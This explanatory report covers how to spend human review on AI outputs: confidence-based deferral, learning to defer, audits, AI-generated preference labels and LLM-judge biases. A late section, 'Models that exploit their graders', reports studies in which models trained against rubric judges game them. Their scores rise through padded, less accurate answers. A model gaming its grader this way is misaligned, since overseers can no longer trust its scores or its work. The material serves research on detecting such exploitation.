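*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of good ranking. The team, led by researchers at Scale AI, tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. One audit question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and verdicts below a confidence threshold were to go to a clinician. The researchers chose each agent's threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

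| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, first half of cases | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy on the agent's more confident verdicts | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Accuracy on its less confident verdicts | about 66% | about 61% |
| Human review needed for 76% reliability | 39.2% | 29.6% |

The agents' accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review to reach the same target. More of Sonnet 5's mistakes were among its less confident verdicts, so a reviewer was more likely to find one. To allow for chance, the researchers required 81 per cent reliability when they chose the thresholds. If they had picked cases at random, people would have had to review nearly half of each agent's cases.

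No clinician reviewed these verdicts; Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would get 90 per cent of the deferred cases right. With perfect reviewers, the agents would have needed review on 27.2 and 25.6 per cent of cases, so most of the gap in their review shares comes from the assumed reviewer errors. The agents' accuracy also differed more on the second half of the cases, where the paper's breakdown by verdict implies about 69 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 75 per cent for Sonnet 5. This did not affect the review shares, because the thresholds were already fixed, but it shows how much results from 375 cases can vary.

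### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for the reviewer's ability, so it may send people cases they are more likely than the model to get wrong. Learning to defer trains the system to recognize which cases people judge better than the model. In its basic form, which treats all errors as equally bad and review as free, the system passes a case to a person when that person is at least as likely as the model to be right.

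Training requires past cases with both the right answer and the expert's answer. The model divides 100 per cent between the possible labels and an extra option, "defer". For each case, training does the following:

1. It raises the share given to the right label.
2. If the expert was right, it also raises the share given to "defer".

In use, the system defers when "defer" has the largest share. Training minimises this quantity, averaged over the cases:

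loss = −log(share of right label) − (1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0) × log(share of "defer")

Suppose that, among scans with a certain appearance, 70 per cent show disease and the expert is right about 80 per cent. The loss is lowest when the shares for "disease", "healthy" and "defer" are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8, or about 39, 17 and 44 per cent. "Defer" has the largest share, so the scan goes to the expert. If the expert were right about only 60 per cent, "disease" would have the largest share and the model would decide.

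An expert's accuracy can change within a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83 per cent of normal mammograms in the early morning but 72 per cent in the late morning. They built a system that adjusts to such changes and tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired during the day and partly recovered after breaks. The system scored an X-ray with a given abnormality above one without it 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 79.2 per cent for ordinary learning to defer.

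The researchers exaggerated the tiredness to make differences between methods visible, so the gain in a hospital would probably be smaller. They also used real answers from three people who had labelled everyday photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. Adjusting to individual reviewers requires a record of their mistakes, and Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use this record to monitor them.

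### Active learning

Developers face a similar choice when they decide which items to pay people to label. Active learning selects the items whose labels should improve the model most. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists strategies such as choosing items the model is unsure about, items on which a group of models disagree, or items whose labels are expected to reduce future errors most. Liu and colleagues note that in RLHF, a developer can choose which annotator to ask as well as which comparison to show them.

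Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, describe a method that processes prompts in batches:

1. Thirty language models answer each prompt.
2. A group of small reward models estimates the quality of each answer, and their disagreement shows how uncertain the estimate is.
3. The system selects two answers to each prompt.
4. An annotator chooses the better one.
5. The reward models learn from the new comparisons before the next batch.

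Pairs in which one answer was probably much better than the other were the most useful for training an assistant. Assistants trained on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs did better on average across four tests than assistants trained on 60,000 random pairs. At the earlier price of $0.67 per comparison, the labels would cost $3,350 to $6,700 instead of $40,200.

Choosing the most uncertain pairs raised the average test score by only 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs and about 0.12 for the best methods. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a comparison between two similarly good answers gives a noisier signal. The savings were also smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons. A language model stood in for the annotators throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how much human labelling the method would save. The method also requires more computing, because 30 models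 answer every prompt.

### Errors made with confidence

Deferral based on confidence fails when a model is confidently wrong. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) gave three small language models questions about company accounts, then ran each question eight more times. Even when all eight new answers matched the original, the original was wrong 15 to 23 per cent of the time. Repeating a question exposes mistakes that vary from run to run, but not those the model makes every time.

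Wang then supposed that people could review 20 per cent of all answers. Selecting answers by the model's word probabilities or its assessment of its own answer caught only 7 to 25 per cent of the confident errors, while random selection would have caught about 20 per cent. A tool that reads the model's internal activity caught 26 to 40 per cent. However, it worked much worse on a different set of financial questions, and it can't be used with a model that customers reach only through a company's servers.

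Small models can be extremely overconfident. On a multilingual reasoning test in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), 63 to 86 per cent of the answers in their most confident fifth were wrong. Larger models can give too many cases the same confidence score. In Chatrath and colleagues' study, Gemini models stated 100 per cent confidence in up to 73 per cent of cases, which made it impossible to rank those cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels and met the 76 per cent target only by sending every case to a clinician.

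Sending more cases to people catches more errors, but the extra reviews may add little. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports that when cases were selected using the confidence of the model Opus, people reviewed about 49 per cent of cases, including 68 per cent of those the model would have got wrong. With a more cautious score, they reviewed 79 per cent of cases, including 87 per cent of the errors. Selecting 79 per cent of cases at random would have caught about 79 per cent of the errors, so the cautious score was only slightly better than chance.

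An agent on a long task may fail without giving any warning. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs. A problem had been flagged in only 31 per cent of them, although 72 per cent contained evidence of the error before the run failed. If an agent asks a person for help only when it notices a problem, it will not ask in most cases like these.

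### A caseload of hard cases

The cases that a system defers usually take longer than average. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes a system for sorting wildlife-camera photographs that would send people about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000. The paper assumes 5 to 10 seconds for a difficult image and 1 second for an easy one. If the difficult images take 10 seconds, the work falls from about 33 hours to 3. That is a saving of about 92 per cent, although the number of images falls by 99 per cent. (The paper compares 3 hours with 302, which assumes 10 seconds for every image.)

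Reviewers may also be wrong more often on these cases than on ordinary work. If clinicians got only 80 per cent of the deferred audits right, the share of audits they would need to review to reach the 76 per cent target would rise to 68.8 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 41.6 per cent for Sonnet 5.

A caseload with a higher share of errors may keep reviewers alert. Suppose 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, and the system defers a tenth of outputs to reviewers, and that tenth contains 60 per cent of the errors. Reviewers then see an error in 6 per cent of their cases instead of 1 per cent. But 94 per cent of the deferred outputs are right, so a reviewer who takes deferral as a sign of error will override many correct outputs.

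### When conditions change

A fixed threshold can give people far more cases to review when conditions change. Hospitals' sepsis models, for example, alert staff when a patient's estimated risk passes a set level. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent, but alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363 a day. If staff had previously needed 80 per cent of the time available for alerts, they would now have needed 114 per cent.

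The number of alerts can also grow slowly. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that alert rates for three conditions rose slightly over the years at one hospital, although the conditions did not become more common. The likely reason was that staff recorded more observations per patient. A second hospital had no such increase.

Too many alerts can make each one less worth checking. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports about 24 false alerts for every true one, so each alert has about a 4 per cent chance of being right. With the earlier figures of $20 per review and $1,000 of damage, such an alert is worth checking if the reviewer catches 70 per cent of problems. If overwork reduced the catch rate to 40 per cent, an alert would need a 5 per cent chance of being right to justify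 a review, so this one would no longer be worth checking. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but few of the remaining ones would be true.

Instead of sending people every case above a risk threshold, an organisation could send them a fixed number of the riskiest cases each day. This prevents overload, but when dangerous cases are unusually common, more of them go through unread. Keeping the threshold is safer if the organisation can add reviewers or slow the AI system down when too many cases exceed it.

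### Random audits

Reviewing only deferred cases does not show how often the system is wrong in the cases it accepts. In a test on financial questions, *Pinocchio* (2026) labelled 571 outputs reliable, of which 27, or 4.7 per cent, were wrong. If review is worthwhile above an error rate of 2.9 per cent, these outputs would be worth reviewing too, but an organisation that never checked them would not know their error rate.

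A random audit sends reviewers some of the accepted cases, whatever the system's confidence. The sample has to be random because one based on confidence would miss the same confident errors. Its size depends on the error rate the organisation wants to rule out:

chance of finding no errors = (1 − error rate)^(number of cases)

If an audit of 299 accepted cases finds no errors, it gives 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, because at a 1 per cent error rate a sample of that size would have only a 5 per cent chance of containing no errors. If the audit finds one error, it needs 473 cases to support the same conclusion. Auditors also miss errors, and if they catch only 70 per cent, an audit that finds none needs 427 cases, which would cost $8,540 at $20 each.

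Small audits can't establish whether a system meets a target when its score is close to it. The agent GLM-5.2 reached 76.2 per cent reliability with only 10.9 per cent review, just above Chatrath and colleagues' target. But with 375 test cases, its true reliability could plausibly have been as low as 72.5 per cent, which is below the target, so it did not qualify. Halving that margin of error would take about four times as many cases. Detecting a change takes even more. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that an error rate has risen from 1 to 2 per cent, an organisation would need to audit about 2,300 cases before the change and another 2,300 after it.

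Audited cases can also help to set the threshold. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that passes on its low-confidence judgements. When its threshold was set with 384 labelled examples instead of 96, the typical share it passed on fell from 32 to 13 per cent, and the measured risk also fell. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when a tired expert has recovered, so they suggest deferring a few extra cases to find out.

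Audits are of little use for very rare disasters. If an error would cost $1 million and a review costs $20, then under the deferral rule a person should review the case unless the chance of error is below about 1 in 35,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is that low, auditors would have to check about 105,000 cases and find no errors. This would cost $2.1 million, even if the auditors never missed an error.

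## Replacing human labels with AI judgements and automatic checks

Random audits use a few human judgements to check many automatic ones. Developers can also replace human labels with preferences from a language model, scores from an LLM judge or automatic checks such as software tests. People have less to label, but they still have to define a good result and check whether the substitute measures it.

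### Preferences from a language model

In 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a way to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels for harm. People wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution". A model answered prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, criticised each answer against a principle and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Next, a model chose the less harmful of two answers according to a principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on those choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness, and the rest of the process worked as in RLHF. Researchers call training on AI comparisons reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

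A few written principles replace thousands of separate human judgements, so one badly worded principle can bias every comparison that relies on it. People therefore have to test the principles as well as write them.

### What a fixed budget buys

Early studies of RLAIF compared equal numbers of human and AI labels, which ignores the difference in price. In November 2026, Banerjee and colleagues compared equal budgets instead. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30, while a synthetic one costs 1.0 cent for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness.

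A small language model wrote the conversations or posts for the synthetic data, along with two possible replies to each. A larger model compared each pair 32 times, with the replies in random order, and the majority decided. Those repeated votes made up about 99 per cent of the cost. With a single vote per pair, a comparison would have cost about 0.05 cents for helpfulness and 0.07 cents for summaries.

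The researchers trained three open models on each kind of data, and an LLM judge compared the results with reference answers. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which more of it helped little or did harm. For helpfulness, the best human data outperformed synthetic data only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. For summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. One model, Qwen-2.5-7B, won 41 per cent of its summary comparisons before any training and 20 per cent after training on 230 human comparisons. It needed about 6,000 comparisons, costing $7,800, to return to its starting level.

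Combining human and synthetic data did not help. When the researchers spent $13,000 on a mixture of the two for another model, Llama-3.1-8B, the model won 52 to 56 per cent of summary comparisons. Its best results were 59 per cent with human data alone and 72 per cent with synthetic data alone.

The $13,000 figure is imprecise because the helpfulness tests included no human budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data could have caught up anywhere in that range. The $1.30 price is also a rough estimate, since it comes from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, and it covers only their pay. But 10,000 human comparisons would fit within $400 only at about 4 cents each, and even the simple TikTok labels cost twice that. The advantage of synthetic data at low budgets therefore doesn't depend on the exact human price.

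The other limitations are more serious. All three trained models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently. The LLM judge agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but they checked only 50 comparisons per task. If the judge and the model that labelled the synthetic data had similar biases, the results would favour that data. The datasets also differed in their answers as well as their labels. The human summary comparisons date from 2020, and the models learned to imitate the preferred summaries, so the low quality of those summaries may have held the models back as much as poor human judgement did.

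The human sources also varied widely in quality. One dataset inferred people's preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and models trained on it did worse than untrained ones. Reddit votes are a poor measure of helpfulness because they may reward a joke or an early comment.

### When more cheap comparisons stop helping

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found a stronger case for human checking. They had trained a reward model on a good set of comparisons and tried to improve it with millions more from public datasets, many of them labelled by language models. Adding 12 million of these comparisons without further checking did not improve on the original model.

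In a smaller test, they added a random set of comparisons and varied how they filtered it. Filtering by language models raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. A separate test compared ways of organising the human work:

| What annotators had | Gain in average score (points) |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
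| Also notes, written by a model, on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI tools and a strict procedure | 3.2 |

Unaided annotators thus added little more than the language models did. The large gain came from people who looked up facts, had an AI tool run the code and then made the final judgement themselves.

The human labels also guided the automatic work. The researchers looked for comparisons that the reward model got wrong, retrieved similar ones from the unchecked pool and had language models label them. Including similar human-labelled examples in each prompt added 0.9 points. This stage produced about a million comparisons. In the next stage, language models and reward models selected millions more without human work, and the final set contained 26 million. The largest overall gains came in that automatic stage, so the human labels mattered mainly because they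 showed the automatic system what to keep.

These results don't contradict those of Banerjee and colleagues. Models with little training can learn a lot from cheap, imperfect comparisons, while a reward model that has already learned from good data needs labels that correct its remaining mistakes. However, the filtering tests covered only the first round, because Liu, Zeng and colleagues could not afford to repeat the whole process.

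### Labels for hateful comments

For a simple label, a model can replace most of the human work. Hakimi and colleagues paid $28 for GPT-5.2 to label 25,974 TikTok comments, compared with $416 for 5,000 human labels. They used the labels to train four small programs that detect hostility to immigrants, then tested the programs on 1,200 comments that several people had labelled. The scores below are macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and gives hostile and other comments equal weight.

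| Program | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

With equal numbers of labels, human labels and GPT-5.2's labels did about equally well on three of the four programs, and GPT-5.2's did better on the fourth. With all its labels, GPT-5.2 beat the human labels on three of the four. An open model, Qwen3.5, roughly matched the human labels when it supplied a similar number.

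The paper estimates that the 3,800 human training labels cost $316 by dividing the total cost evenly among the comments. But only one person labelled each training comment, while three or six people labelled each test comment. Dividing the total evenly among the individual judgements instead gives about $165 for training and $250 for testing. Model labels were still cheaper than human training labels, but by a factor of about six rather than eleven. They replaced only the training labels, so most of the human cost, the $250 for testing, would remain.

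The wording of the task affected how many comments GPT-5.2 flagged. It flagged 21.8 per cent when it answered the same two questions as the annotators, but 30.2 per cent when a single question covered everything. With one question, it tended to treat any negative comment that mentioned immigration as hostile.

Programs trained on GPT-5.2's labels made about 2.2 false alarms for every hostile comment they missed, almost the same as those trained on human labels (2.1). With Qwen3.5's labels, the figure was 3.2. All the programs trained on AI labels also made more of their mistakes with high confidence. The share of errors made with confidence above 90 per cent was 2 to 14 per cent with human labels, 11 to 30 per cent with GPT-5.2's and 21 to 39 per cent with Qwen3.5's. A website that sends only uncertain cases to moderators would therefore miss more of these errors.

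More labels from the same model would not remove its consistent mistakes. GPT-5.2 labelled comments about border control as hostile at a rate 49 percentage points higher than annotators did. There were too few of these comments to affect the overall scores much, but a website using such a model could wrongly remove many comments about border policy.

### Rubrics and software tests

With a rubric, an LLM judge can grade work that has no single right answer. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) collected 615 questions from business school case studies, along with the solutions that experts had written for instructors. Language models turned each solution into a checklist and an LLM judge marked each point as met or not, so the grading standard still came from experts.

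Patel and colleagues had three people with grading experience write their own checklists and assign their own scores before seeing the automatic ones. The human and automatic scores had a correlation of 0.54, but this is based on ten answers that all three people graded. Three LLM judges ranked the three tested models in the same order overall, but they agreed on the full order for only 35 per cent of individual questions. The average scores are therefore more trustworthy than any single grade. The researchers also warn that a checklist does not catch false or irrelevant claims added to an answer.

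Software tests avoid some of these problems because they check what a program does. To check a bug fix, a developer usually runs two sets of tests. One set failed before the fix and should now pass, which shows that the bug is gone. The other passed before and should still pass, which shows that the fix has not broken anything else that the tests cover.

Tests can still miss qualities that matter. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some make better engineering choices. Code that passes may be hard to maintain. Tests also need a realistic setting. Another researcher complained about useless training environments built on buggy copies of websites, where a model could fail because the copy was broken. Even with proof checkers, the strictest automatic checks, people must confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. A developer who uses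 tests therefore still pays experts to build tasks, but can reuse those tasks many times.

### Biases of LLM judges

An LLM judge may prefer an answer because of its position. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order changed which summary won in 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Choosing at random would change the winner half the time. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, whether that summary came first or second.

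These summaries were close in length and probably in quality, so choosing between them was hard. But position bias also affects questions with known answers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60 to 69 per cent of pairs where swapping the order did not change their verdict, and on 47 to 51 per cent of pairs where it did. A changed verdict is therefore a useful sign that the judge is close to guessing.

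A developer can run every comparison in both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as a tie, or send them to a person. This doubles the judging cost. Zarei and colleagues also let judges call the summaries equal and had them assess each criterion separately. Together these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent. The researchers did not test whether the verdicts also came closer to human judgement.

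The order of criteria in a rubric matters too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering them changed the top answer for 15 to 41 per cent of prompts. The examples in a judge's prompt can also distort its scores. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples that mostly accepted answers raised a model's measured accuracy by up to 26.8 percentage points, even though its answers had not changed. Examples that mostly rejected answers did not cause a similar drop. A balanced set of examples removed the inflation, though the researchers tested only one judge.

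Judges can also favour their own writing, which is called self-preference bias. It is hard to measure because a model that gives its own answers high scores may have written better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that avoid this problem by using tasks with checkable answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on tasks involving images, though the bias was weak in GPT-4o. But Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries. Using a judge from another company is a sensible precaution and also reduces the risk that the judge favours related models.

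Replacing human annotators with LLM judges may not remove biases that the judges learned from human annotations. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, LLM judges favoured agreeable answers more strongly than people did, and the gap was wider for vague answers. Some of this difference may come from the human comparisons used to train the judges, but the experiment did not trace the cause.

Correcting for length can go too far. In the news experiment, the longer summary won 74 per cent of decided comparisons at first, and 57 per cent after the researchers made all the summaries similar in length. That was reasonable for summaries with a fixed word limit, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which methods for reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Developers need people to judge when extra detail is useful.

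### Models that exploit their graders

An AI judge that makes few mistakes on ordinary answers may make many more once a model is trained to maximize its scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias and random error. As with flattery in human ratings, training can increase the bias along with the quality, so the score can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

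Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by training a small model on medical and science questions. An LLM judge decided which points of a rubric each answer met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the judge's newly credited points against three stronger models and calculated how many all three rejected.

| Judge used in training | Subject | Points wrongly credited before training | New credits rejected by all three stronger models |
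|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The last two columns measure different things, because the percentages before training are shares of all rubric points, judged against the stronger models' majority view. Even so, they show that a test on ordinary answers can be misleading. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the stronger models on 83 per cent of medical rubric points, but by the end of training most of the new credits it gave in medicine were wrong.

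Many of the false credits had simple causes. The judge accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, assumed the answer made a claim that it didn't, or gave credit for mentioning the right topic without the required fact. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

A better judge could not make up for a faulty rubric. After training with GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

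The rubrics put about 90 per cent of their weight on things an answer should contain and less than 9 per cent on errors or other faults it should avoid. A model could therefore gain points by writing more, even if it added false claims. This explanation is plausible, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by changing the weights. Their reference was also a panel of language models, which could share faults with the training judges. However, the panel agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

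Developers can check whether a model is exploiting its training judge by having a second, stronger judge grade some answers during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for the point where the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall. A fixed bias in either judge could not produce that pattern, because it would shift that judge's scores by the same amount throughout. But if training exploits a fault that both judges share, both scores may rise, and people need to read some of the answers to notice the problem.

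### Correcting a judge with a human sample

A small set of human labels can correct a judge's average score. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for doing this, combines the judge's scores for every item with human scores for a random sample:

corrected average = judge's average over all items + average of (human score − judge's score) over the sample

Suppose a judge marks 80 per cent of 10,000 answers as correct. People check a random sample of 200, of which the judge had accepted 156. They reject 24 of those and accept 6 that the judge had rejected, so they accept 138 in total. The average difference between the human and judge scores is:

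(6 − 24) / 200 = −0.09

The corrected estimate is 80 − 9, or 71 per cent, compared with 69 per cent from the human labels alone. The corrected figure is higher because the judge accepted 80 per cent of all the answers but only 78 per cent of the sample, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average.

The formula does not require the judge to be accurate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the formula gives the right result on average for a random sample of any size. The judge's accuracy affects only the margin of error, which is about 5.3 percentage points here at 95 per cent confidence. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.4 points, and reaching 5.3 points without the judge would take about 295 labels. The judge therefore saves about 95 labels, or roughly a third of the human work.

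A better judge saves many more human labels. If people disagreed with the judge on only 8 of the 200 answers, rejecting 5 that it had accepted and accepting 3 that it had rejected, the margin would fall to about 2.9 points. Matching that without the judge would take more than 800 human labels. A judge whose verdicts were unrelated to quality would make the estimate worse, with a margin of about 8.5 points. A refined version of the method avoids this by giving the judge's scores less weight when they add little information.

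With very small samples, the estimated difference may still be far from the true one. The software from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports a corrected result only if there are at least 15 human labels. The sample must also be random.

A developer may instead want to know how closely a judge's scores follow human scores, before deciding whether to use it. Unell and colleagues propose a way to choose a more representative sample for this purpose:

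1. Other language models score all the items.
2. The developer draws 20 random samples and calculates how closely the judge agrees with the other models in each.
3. People label the sample in which that agreement is closest to its level across all the items.

In tests, the method needed 32.5 per cent fewer human labels than a single random sample to reach the same accuracy, which would have saved $1,041.67 on one set of medical texts. However, its estimates are not guaranteed to be right on average, and it works only if the AI judge's agreement with other models is a good guide to its agreement with people.

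None of these methods identifies which individual answers the judge got wrong, so correcting the average does not fix the rewards used in training. The correction can also go out of date. If people had checked GPT-4o-mini's medical grading only at the start, they would have missed the later rise in false credits. To keep the correction accurate, they would have to label a new random sample of answers as training continued.
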